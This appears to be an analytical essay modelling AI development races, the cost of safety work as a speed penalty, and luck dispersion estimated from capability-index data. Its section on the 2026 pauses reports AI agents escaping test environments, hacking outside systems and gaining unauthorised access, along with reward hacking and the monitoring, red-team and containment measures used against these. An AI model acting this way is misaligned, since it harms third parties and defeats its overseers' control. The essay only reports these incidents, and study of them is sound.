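Copying reduces how far behind a developer finishes, which is valuable if the reward depends on the size of the gap, as it might in an ordinary market where customers will accept a slightly weaker product. It helps much less if the reward depends only on who crosses a threshold first. If the first developer to cross it can entrench itself, as in the scenarios of lasting dominance that Sytsma examined, finishing two weeks late is no better than finishing two months late.

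In the basic lognormal race, copying does not change the odds. Each developer's luck sets its speed for the whole race, so from a level start the faster one leads immediately. The slower one can narrow the gap by copying, but it has less to copy as it gets closer and never takes the lead. With δ = 5% and σ = 0.2, A still wins 42.8% of races, but the winning margins are smaller.

If luck changes from month to month, copying helps A slightly. It removes much of the effect of early luck and early penalties, so the result depends mostly on the last year or so. Random swings are larger relative to a steady handicap over a shorter period. In a 24-month race with a 10% monthly catch-up rate, A's chance of winning would rise from 42.8% to about 44%.

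Sharing more knowledge could even make safety work reduce a developer's chance of winning by more. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, warned that openness about source code and science could tighten the competition, making it more likely that a developer could not win while using any safety method that causes delay. Under the formula, this could happen because published research can erase head starts and increase the share of luck that rivals have in common. With σ = 0.5 and a 5% penalty, raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers A's chance from 41% to 23%, even though neither developer has become more predictable on its own.

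## Long races and other models of chance

In the lognormal race, each developer draws its luck once and keeps it for the whole race, so a developer that turns out to be 20% faster than expected is 20% faster every month. Much of the luck in research is shorter-lived. A failed training run can ruin one month without affecting the next. Over a long race, this kind of luck partly cancels out, but the speed penalty does not.

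### Luck that averages out

In this model, the 24 months of work consist of n equal stages, and each developer draws a new speed, with dispersion σ, at the start of each stage. A works at 95% of the speed it draws. Each developer's finishing time is the sum of its n stage times.

A stage time is a fixed amount of work divided by a lognormal speed, so it is lognormal too. Its standard deviation, as a fraction of its mean, is √(e^(σ²) − 1), or 0.53 when σ = 0.5. Adding up n independent stages divides this fraction by √n. The total is not exactly lognormal, but a lognormal with the same mean and variance comes very close. Its dispersion is

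σₙ = √( ln( 1 + (e^(σ²) − 1) / n ) )

and σₙ takes the place of σ in the formula for A's win probability. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 5%:

| Stages | Dispersion over the whole race | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 47.1% |
| 10 | 0.167 | 41.4% |
| 100 | 0.053 | 24.8% |

A more precise approximation changes these win probabilities by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Simply dividing σ by √n gives a dispersion of 0.050 for 100 stages and a win probability of 23.4%, which is slightly too low because this method ignores how much a few very slow stages can add to the total.

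If both developers draw new luck every month, again with σ = 0.5, the length of the race matters. A 5% penalty leaves A with a 43% chance of winning a six-month race, 37% in a two-year race and 30% in a five-year race. The ground A loses to the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the race, while the spread of luck grows only with its square root, so in a race four times as long the penalty is about twice as large relative to luck. With enough stages, A's chance falls towards zero and the cliff seen in the race without luck returns.

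The number of stages depends on how long a spell of good or bad luck lasts, which may have nothing to do with the developer's project plan. If a chip shortage or a wrong technical bet typically takes six months to work through, a two-year race has only about four independent stages, and A wins 44.5% of the time.

Some luck probably lasts for the whole race. For example, one developer may have started with a better approach without anyone knowing it yet. The variances of lasting and passing luck add, so even a modest amount of lasting luck limits how far A's chance falls as the race gets longer. If each developer has lasting luck with σ = 0.2 on top of the monthly luck, A's chance in the five-year race is 43% instead of 30%. However long the race, A's chance never falls below the 42.8% that lasting luck alone would give.

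This makes σ easy to misjudge. Someone who puts the month-to-month variation in a developer's output straight into the lognormal formula will underestimate the penalty. They also need to know how long runs of good or bad months tend to last.

### Waiting for one breakthrough

At the other extreme, the whole race may depend on a single discovery. Economists have studied this case since at least the 1970s in models of patent races, where firms compete to make an invention first. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for a random completion date, and the firm with the earliest date takes the whole reward. Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) reworked the model, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published their own patent-race model the same year.

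The discovery arrives at a constant rate. If B's rate is 2.9% a month, B has roughly a 2.9% chance of making the discovery in any month that begins without one, whether B has been working for a week or for five years. This rate gives the familiar median of 24 months, but the spread is very wide, with B finishing between about 6 and 64 months in two races out of three.

Write λ for B's rate. A's rate is (1 − δ)λ. In a very short interval, each developer's chance of making the discovery is its rate multiplied by the length of the interval, and the chance that both make it is negligible. So if somebody has just made the discovery, the probability that it was A is A's share of the combined rate:

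A's win probability = (1 − δ)λ / [ (1 − δ)λ + λ ] = (1 − δ) / (2 − δ)

This share is the same at every moment, so it is also A's chance of winning the race. It is 48.7% at a 5% penalty and 47.4% at a 10% penalty.

To compare this with the lognormal race, subtract the win probability from one half. The loss is δ / (2(2 − δ)), which is about δ/4 when δ is small. The small-penalty rule for the lognormal race gives a loss of δ / (2σ√π). The two are equal when

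σ = 2/√π ≈ 1.13

In a lognormal race with σ = 1.13, one standard deviation of good luck triples a developer's speed. These races also closely match breakthrough races when the developers are far from evenly matched. If A works at half speed, it wins 33.3% of breakthrough races and 33.2% of these lognormal races.

A search for the best idea gives the same odds. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a result by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe about firms that run many independent trials, where the firm with the best single outcome wins. If A can run 95 trials and B can run 100, each of the 195 outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so A wins with probability 95/195, or 48.7%.

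Here δ is again the share of speed (now the discovery rate) that a developer loses to safety work. This can differ from the share of its budget that it diverts to safety. Loury allows for increasing as well as diminishing returns, and a small project may have increasing returns. If it does, a developer that diverts 5% of its budget loses more than 5% of its discovery rate.

The more serious problem is that a developer that has searched for three years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday, so no developer can have a head start. The timing of a pause also makes no difference. If A stops for six weeks at any point before either side succeeds, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 48%. In the lognormal race, the same pause lowered A's chance far more near the finish.

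*Research and Development with a Generalized Hazard Function* lets the chance of success vary more freely with investment than the earlier model does, and finds that firms with perfect patent protection invest more as time passes. The formula for A's chance still holds under such changes as long as A's rate stays at the same fraction of B's. But the chance of success in that paper still depends only on current investment.

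*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* instead makes the chance of discovery depend on accumulated experience. If two firms would both lose money by competing until one of them succeeds, an arbitrarily small head start is enough to keep the follower out. A developer that has given up can't win by luck, so all the odds in these models assume that A keeps going when it is slightly behind.

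A race may also require several breakthroughs in succession. Suppose each developer needs ten and makes them at a constant rate. Each new breakthrough has a 48.7% chance of being A's, and the first developer to reach ten wins, as in a best-of-19 series of games. A's chance of winning is 45.5%, lower than the 48.7% it would have if the race took only one breakthrough, because even very large luck starts to average out when a developer needs it repeatedly.

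### Contest functions based on ratios

Economists often skip the story about luck and write down the win probability directly. The commonest contest function depends on the ratio between the two sides' efforts. With speeds in place of efforts, it is

A's win probability = (A's speed)^m / [ (A's speed)^m + (B's speed)^m ]

The exponent m measures decisiveness, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also vary in their model of technology races. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at m = 1 it has the same odds as the breakthrough race. In the limit as m grows, the faster side always wins. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that this limit matches Lanchester's equations of military combat, in which the larger force, after adjusting for fighting effectiveness, is certain to win.

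The exponent m implies a particular kind of luck. Jia and colleagues show that the ratio form arises when luck multiplies effort and follows a particular skewed distribution. In a race, that distribution makes a developer's chance of finishing in the next short interval, if it hasn't finished already, proportional to its time at work raised to the power m − 1. When m is above 1, earlier work therefore raises this chance. With m = 2, for example, the chance doubles when the time at work doubles.

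Translating m into σ takes one more step. A's odds against B are (1 − δ)^m, so the logarithm of the odds is m × ln(1 − δ), or about −mδ. Near an even race, a small change in log odds changes the probability by a quarter as much, so the penalty costs A about mδ/4. Setting this equal to the lognormal loss gives

m ≈ 1.13/σ

A dispersion of 0.2 corresponds to m = 5.64, and a dispersion of 0.5 to m = 2.26. With m = 5.64, A wins 42.8% of races at a 5% penalty and 35.6% at a 10% penalty, almost exactly as in the lognormal race with σ = 0.2. The two models differ noticeably only when the penalty is severe. At δ = 30%, A wins 11.8% of races under the ratio form and 10.4% under the lognormal, because extreme luck is a little more common under the ratio form.

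(Matching the standard deviations of log speed would give m = 1.28/σ instead, which is less accurate for small penalties.)

### Contest functions based on gaps

The logit form depends on the difference between the two sides. Applied to arrival dates, it is

A's win probability = 1 / [ 1 + e^(κ × (A's date − B's date)) ]

where the dates are the ones each developer would meet with average luck, and κ measures how sensitive the odds are to each month of lead. Gan uses this form, with κ fitted at 0.075 a month.

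*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both forms from general axioms. Jia and colleagues show that multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves the odds unchanged under the ratio form, while adding the same amount to both leaves them unchanged under the logit form. For a race, the choice between the forms depends on whether a six-week lag affects the odds less in a five-year project than in a six-month one. It does under the ratio form, but under the logit form applied to dates, the lag has the same effect in both projects.

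A steady 5% penalty makes A 1.26 months late after 24 months of work and 3.16 months late after 60. Near a tie, the gap is about δ times the length of the race, T, so the translation is

κ ≈ m/T ≈ 1.13/(σT)

With σ = 0.2 and T = 24 months, κ is about 0.235 a month. The two forms then nearly agree about the 24-month race but differ for races of other lengths. If A has a three-month lead and faces no penalty, the logit form gives A a 67% chance of winning whether B has 24 months left or six. The ratio form gives A 68% in the first case and 98% in the second, because A then has only half as much work left as B.

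The better form depends on the source of the uncertainty. If a surprise makes all the work 20% slower, the delay grows with the size of the project, and the ratio form fits. If a chip delivery or government approval might take three months longer than planned, the delay is the same for short and long projects, and the logit form is more natural. The logit form also suits a commercial prize that depends on how many months ahead the winner is.

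Hirshleifer proposed the logit form for a different reason. Under the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything if its opponent makes any. If neither side makes an effort, the smallest effort by one of them raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so peace can't be stable. Under the logit form, a side that makes no effort keeps some chance of winning, and peace can last. He thought the ratio form suited battles with full information and no place to hide, and the logit form suited conflicts with refuges, imperfect information and tired victors.

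In the AI pause model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can still beat an equal rival that races, because the logit form compares the states' capability and safety levels, not the times at which they would finish. This result is plausible for a temporary pause but not for a permanent one, since a developer cannot finish if it never resumes work.

### The same penalty in every model

Frontier development probably involves several of these kinds of chance. A failed experiment sets a developer back only briefly, while the effects of a poor choice of approach or a badly delayed data centre can last for most of a race. A model with only monthly luck therefore probably overstates the harm from the penalty. The single-breakthrough model probably understates it, because much of the progress in language models has come from steadily adding computing power.

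The table gives A's win probability at δ = 5% for races with 6, 24 and 60 months of work at typical speed. The contest functions in the last two rows use values of m and κ that match a lognormal race with σ = 0.2 and 24 months of work.

| Model of chance | 6 months | 24 months | 60 months | Situation it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No luck | 0% | 0% | 0% | Routine work on a fully predictable schedule |
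| Lasting luck, σ = 0.2 | 42.8% | 42.8% | 42.8% | A familiar approach whose overall pace is fairly predictable |
| Lasting luck, σ = 0.5 | 47.1% | 47.1% | 47.1% | A new approach that may prove much better or worse than expected |
| New luck each month, σ = 0.5 | 43.3% | 36.9% | 29.9% | Many separate experiments whose failures have no lasting effect |
| Monthly luck (σ = 0.5) and lasting luck (σ = 0.2) | 45.1% | 43.7% | 43.2% | A research programme with passing setbacks and an approach of uncertain quality |
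| One breakthrough | 48.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | A search for one missing idea |
| Ten breakthroughs in succession | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | A capability that needs a series of separate discoveries |
| Ratio form, m = 5.64 | 42.8% | 42.8% | 42.8% | Surprises that grow with the size of the project |
| Logit form on dates, κ = 0.235 a month | 48.1% | 42.6% | 32.3% | Delays of similar length in short and long projects, such as deliveries and approvals |

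## How much speed safety work costs

The calculations so far assumed a value for the speed penalty δ, usually 5%. No AI developer seems to have published its own δ, which would be hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have worked without the safety effort. Companies and outside analysts have instead published figures that are easier to measure, such as the price of safety tests, the computing power used for monitoring, and the length of pauses in training.

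Only some safety work slows A down. Paying an outside group $25 million to test a system slows A only if the money would otherwise have bought faster research. Chips and researchers are scarcer than money, so diverting them usually slows A, though not always in proportion to the amount diverted. A pause delays A directly.

### Estimates of 2% or less

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates what safety laws would cost American developers. It considers bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their systems could help cause mass casualties.

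Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests. Alexander guessed that their budgets were $5 million and $15 million a year, and rounded the total up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so testing would add at most about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested raising the estimate tenfold, to 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for rules that might follow, such as outside safety audits and chips that report their location. He estimated that a 2% cost would reduce America's advantage over China in computing power from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

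The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, similarly estimated that compulsory tests before release would cost the developers of the most powerful models less than 0.5% of their upfront training costs.

Both percentages depend heavily on the cost of the training run. The Center cites a prediction that training costs will reach $1 billion by 2027, while Alexander's figure for a single model is at least $25 billion. His $25 million of testing would be 0.1% of a $25 billion run but 2.5% of a $1 billion run.

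Safety work that costs little money can still slow development a lot, since a very cheap test could hold up a whole project if everyone has to wait for the result.

### Whether testing slows everything else

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, argues that Alexander's estimate works only if a company can separate testing from its other work, which no real organisation can do. People have to coordinate with the testers, and this slows every round of experiment and improvement. The essay gives the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in the legal department but, in the essay's view, strain the business by far more than 2.5%. The essay also suggests that compliance work might put off the young engineers AI companies most want to hire.

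Alexander replied that his tenfold markup for complexity, staff and delay already covered this, so adding more for coordination would be double counting. The essay's author accepted 1–2% as a reasonable insider's estimate of the overhead, but still saw friction as a limit on how fast an organisation can move rather than as overhead.

Alexander is right about the double counting, but the markup is a few unnamed people's informal guess about cost, not time. The Facebook example is no better as evidence, because nobody has measured how much the lawyers slow the company down.

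How much safety work slows A down depends on how often other work has to wait for it. Suppose A's researchers work in cycles of ten working days, in which they run an experiment, study the result and choose the next one. A safety check that runs alongside the next experiment adds no time. A half-day approval that everyone has to wait for makes each cycle 10.5 days long, which slows A by 4.8% even if the approval costs almost nothing. If only one cycle in five needs approval, the slowdown falls to 1%.

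The laws Alexander discussed mostly concern company policies and the testing of powerful models. They would probably interrupt few research cycles, so his low figure is plausible for them. The objection is stronger for the monitoring and security rules developers introduced in 2026, because these rules apply to everyday research.

### From computing power and staff to speed

Converting computing power into speed requires an elasticity, which describes how strongly speed responds to computing power. If speed is proportional to research computing power raised to the power ε, a developer that diverts a share c of that computing power has a speed penalty of

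δ = 1 − (1 − c)^ε

For small cuts, δ is close to ε × c. With ε = 0.5, speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, so a 2% cut in computing power reduces speed by about 1%. The table shows how much δ depends on ε.

| Cut in research computing power | δ if ε = 0.25 | δ if ε = 0.5 | δ if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 20% |
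| 50% | 15.9% | 29.3% | 50% |

Gan assumes an elasticity of 0.5 rather than estimating it from data. A value near 1 would make sense if every chip did equally useful work, and a low value if researchers ran their most promising experiments first, because a small cut would then remove only the least promising ones.

The table gives the loss of pace at any moment. Over a whole project in Gan's model, the loss is smaller because the stock of chips grows. This is why the earlier example of halving research computing power gave a δ of about 19% rather than 29%. A 2% cut delays the 18-month project by a little over three days, a δ of 0.6%.

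The slowdown also depends on how the company would otherwise have used the computing power. Gan assumes that companies devote 5% of their computing power to safety and 50% to capability research, and use the rest to serve customers. If the 5% would otherwise have gone to serving customers, safety work does not slow research. If it would have gone to capability research, the company could have finished about half a month sooner, so δ is about 3%.

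OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. Automated detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to larger systems, which examine what the model did and why. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (RL) that involve tools, once a model is above a certain level of capability. In RL, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so developers have to run the model a great deal.

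The effect on speed depends on how much of the research OpenAI monitors in this way. If it monitors half, and has a fixed number of chips, work that used to need 100 chips now needs 110. With ε = 0.5, δ is then 4.7%. If OpenAI monitors only a tenth of the research, δ is about 1%. OpenAI has not said which share is closer to the actual one, and it notes that the extra computing power needed varies substantially between workloads.

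Figures for staff are less complete. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most of them were probably not working on new capabilities, so the move may have delayed products more than research.

A later move probably mattered more for speed. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and other safety projects. If they made up a tenth of those teams, and speed is proportional to the square root of team size, the move would slow development by about 5% while it lasted. Both assumptions are guesses.

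### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI checked its research workloads one by one before letting them resume.

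OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted about five and a half weeks.

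A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October. This pause probably slowed OpenAI more per day than the first, because it stopped the company's internal use of its frontier models as well as RL training. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. When training resumed, the company blocked internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes.

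OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that the head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026). OpenAI said its safety requirements might delay other releases, but it did not announce a general halt.

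Anthropic had begun to slow parts of its work earlier in the year. In April, it stopped all changes to its RL environments (the practice tasks and scoring rules its models train on) for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. Around the same time, it moved the 150 engineers and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work.

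In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It paused some of those tests and also paused training in its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most RL training had resumed. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay on the website LessWrong, says the training pause was plausibly much more expensive than the testing pause.

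On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling the delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said he would extend it if safety progress was not good enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic was also holding back the general release of new frontier models, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays".

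Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company kept releasing products throughout. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But companies may have reasons to exaggerate how much they give up to be careful, so "great cost" and "substantial" are weak evidence about δ, and the dates are more useful.

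### Converting a pause into a speed penalty

A developer that stops completely for two weeks in a year does 50 weeks of work in 52, so its δ for that year is 3.8%. In the running example with σ = 0.2, a pause like this every year would lower A's chance of winning from 50% to 44.5%. If A paused for two weeks only once in the 24-month race, the drop would be about half as large.

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or 6.8% of a year, and Anthropic's six-week delay is 11.5% of a year. The companies would have lost that much of a year's progress only if all progress had stopped. A better estimate multiplies the length of the pause by the share of progress that stopped. If RL training on the latest models would have produced a third of OpenAI's progress during its two-week pause in that training, OpenAI lost 1.3% of a year's progress. The true loss may be smaller, because a pause frees chips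 for other experiments and gives engineers time for repairs they would have needed to make later anyway.

This estimate is too low if other work depends on the part that stopped. If a developer can't start its next model until its largest training run is finished, pausing that run for five and a half weeks delays everything after it by the same amount, or 10.6% of a year. If the developer had two months of other preparation to do before it needed the results, the same pause would cause no delay. OpenAI's case may have been somewhere in between. Liu (2026), in *Slamming on the Brakes*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon but thought the pause would affect later ones.

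Holding back a finished model does not in itself delay a company in reaching that capability. OpenAI, for example, already had GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to release it. *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is a large loss in a race for customers, but Anthropic had the model the whole time. In a race to reach a capability first, a company that delays a release mainly loses revenue and user feedback, which may slow its later work.

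The same is true of safeguards that make a product worse. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to computer security. This disruption is part of the safety tax, but it mostly affects users.

One of Anthropic's new rules would slow research more directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The delay depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. If it makes researchers 20% faster, they lose 2.3 days of progress by working without it for two weeks. With four such models a year, δ would be about 2.6%. Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. That would slow each developer more, but it would not change their relative chances of winning if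 it slowed them all equally.

Some of the delays in 2026 were also shared. Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to disclose a temporary pause in some advanced training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI had paused some of its own training the same summer, so part of the delay cancels out in a race between the two.

The table gives a one-year δ for each of the main ways safety work slows development. The rows for computing power use the square-root rule, and the shares of progress that stopped are illustrative.

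| Source of the cost | Assumption | δ over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and compliance at 1–2% of training costs | All of it comes out of research computing power | 0.5–1% |
| Monitoring with a 20% overhead | Covers half of research computing power | 4.7% |
| One two-week pause | A third of progress stops | 1.3% |
| One two-week pause | All progress stops | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's two pauses (25 days) | Half of progress stops | 3.4% |
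| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Half of progress stops | 5.8% |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | All progress stops | 11.5% |

A δ of 1% or less is therefore plausible for a developer that only tests its finished systems. A developer that monitors much of its training and pauses part of it once or twice a year might lose roughly 3–10% of its speed. This range is a rough judgement, and it includes the 5% used in the running example. Small estimates like Alexander's are compatible with the large slowdowns of 2026 because they mostly concern different kinds of safety work.

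### Time that safety work saves

All these figures leave out the time that safety work can save by preventing delays. The δ in the formula for A's chance of winning should have that time subtracted. OpenAI paused its training last summer because its own models had broken into other companies' systems. Having too few safeguards caused some of that delay, and a careless developer like B might well face a similar one.

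Anthropic has described several cases in which checking its training probably saved work. In February it noticed that a model in training had begun reward hacking, or finding ways to score well without doing the task, so it threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. It had not detected the same problem in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. When Anthropic froze its RL environments in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks and scoring rules that a model could cheat. Training on a broken task wastes computing power, so repairing it presumably helps capabilities as well as safety.

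Anthropic also tested what happens without such repairs by training a large model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved as much. This suggests that removing faulty environments makes incidents like OpenAI's less likely. But Anthropic was assessing its own work, and its efforts in the spring did not prevent the incidents it disclosed in July or the pause that followed.

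Whether safety work prevents as much delay as it causes depends on how much it lowers the chance of an incident and how long an incident would stop work. If an incident would halt everything for two weeks, safety work with a direct δ of 1% must lower the yearly chance of an incident by 26 percentage points, for example from 40% to 14%, to make up for its own delay. If only a third of progress stopped for those two weeks, the reduction would have to be 78 points, which is hardly credible. If an incident halted everything for three months, four points would be enough. Alexander similarly argues that modest regulation now could prevent much harsher regulation after a disaster.

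Safety work can also make models more useful. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at persisting with tasks, but OpenAI would not sell it until it behaved more reliably. *Contra Scott* describes much of AI safety as ordinary engineering that a company would have to do anyway, such as making sure a model does what people ask. Such work should not count towards δ if B does it too. The Center for AI Policy adds that testing could increase public trust and encourage more businesses to adopt AI. The extra revenue might eventually pay for more chips, although the effect on speed would be indirect and slow.

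Better security could also protect a lead. Alexander points out that a data centre secure enough to keep a hostile AI in also keeps foreign spies out, which would make it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing a model. *Contra Scott* gives two reasons to doubt that this would help much: AI companies already spend heavily on cybersecurity, and Chinese progress does not currently seem to depend on theft. If so, extra security would for now make up for little of the time it takes, though it would matter more if rivals began to rely on stolen models.

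## How much development speed varies among frontier developers

The σ = 0.2 in the running example was only an illustration. No developer seems to have published an estimate of its own σ. But several companies have passed the same capability levels on public tests, and the time each took to get from one level to the next gives a rough idea of how much luck matters.

Some of the difference between two developers' speeds is predictable. If A has twice as many chips as B, observers will expect A to be faster, and this expected advantage belongs in the numerator of the formula, next to the speed penalty. σ covers only the differences those observers could not have predicted. Outsiders also usually see only a model's release, so a company that finishes a model in March and releases it in June looks three months slower than it was.

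### Estimating σ from finishing times

Suppose A and B start from the same capability level and both reach a higher one, A after 12 months and B after 15. B took 1.25 times as long, and the logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223. If nobody had a reason to expect either developer to be faster, this log ratio is the result of luck. It comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of σ√2. On average, a value from a bell curve lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from the centre, so the typical size of the log ratio is

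σ√2 × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

Dividing 0.223 by 1.13 gives σ ≈ 0.2.

If observers did expect a difference, they should subtract it first. For example, if they expected A to be 10% faster because of its extra chips, that would account for 0.095 of the log ratio, and the remaining 0.128 would imply a σ of only 0.11.

The times of just two developers provide very little information about σ, because two developers can finish close together by chance even when luck varies a lot. A log ratio of 0.223 is compatible with any σ from about 0.08 to 2.5 (a 90% range). The standard deviation of the logarithms of several developers' times is a better measure, and it estimates σ directly.

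Luck that all the developers share does not affect the result of either method. The result therefore estimates σ√(1 − ρ) and can go into the basic formula without a further correction for ρ. This holds only if the developers cover the interval at about the same time.

Shockley's work on research output and the studies of project schedules support only the shape of the distribution, so its width has to be estimated from data on AI developers.

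### Speeds on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

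OpenAI went from 128.8 points with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a gain of 16.9 points a year. Anthropic went from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a gain of 16.5 points a year. Taken alone, speeds this close would imply a σ of about 0.02, and a 5% penalty would then leave A with a 6% chance of winning. But this is one pair of companies, and all four models set records when they came out, so the comparison measures both companies at their best.

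A fairer comparison uses the same starting and finishing scores for every developer. The table shows when each of seven developers first released a model with at least 130 points and one with at least 155. The last column adjusts for some models overshooting these levels by several points.

| Developer | First at 130 or more | First at 155 or more | Months between | Points gained a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
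| OpenAI | o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 | 16.0 | 18.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max, January 2025 | Qwen 3.8 Max, August 2026 | 18.2 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, August 2026 | 19.5 | 13.5 |
| xAI | Grok-2, December 2024 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
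| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 21.8 | 14.2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 22.6 | 13.0 |

The logarithms of the seven times have a standard deviation of 0.15. The developers took 15 to 23 months, which makes the interval convenient for the 24-month running example.

The figure is sensitive to small choices. If the finish is 154.5 points instead of 155, Google's time drops from 22.6 months to 16.9, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 154.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's time drops by more than two months for the same reason, and the spread falls to 0.11. Measuring speed in points gained per year instead of months taken also gives 0.11, as does assuming that each developer's capability rose steadily between its releases.

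Seven developers are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the logarithms of their speeds follow a bell curve, a measured spread of 0.15 is compatible with a true spread of 0.11 to 0.29, and a measured spread of 0.11 is compatible with a true spread of 0.08 to 0.21.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 153.0 to 157.2. At 14 points a year, that spread of about four points equals more than three months of progress, so OpenAI may not have reached 155 points in December 2025.

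### Release dates

OpenAI and Anthropic both went from 130 to above 160 points, so their times can be split into shorter stages.

| Stage | OpenAI (months) | Anthropic (months) | σ implied by this stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 to 140 points | 3.2 | 8.2 | 0.84 |
| 140 to 150 points | 7.7 | 11.4 | 0.35 |
| 150 to 160 points | 8.5 | 4.1 | 0.65 |
| 130 to 160 points | 19.3 | 23.6 | 0.18 |

Estimates of σ average roughly 0.6 for the short stages but only 0.18 for the whole interval. Some decrease is normal because luck that changes from month to month partly averages out, but averaging over three independent stages would only reduce 0.6 to about 0.36.

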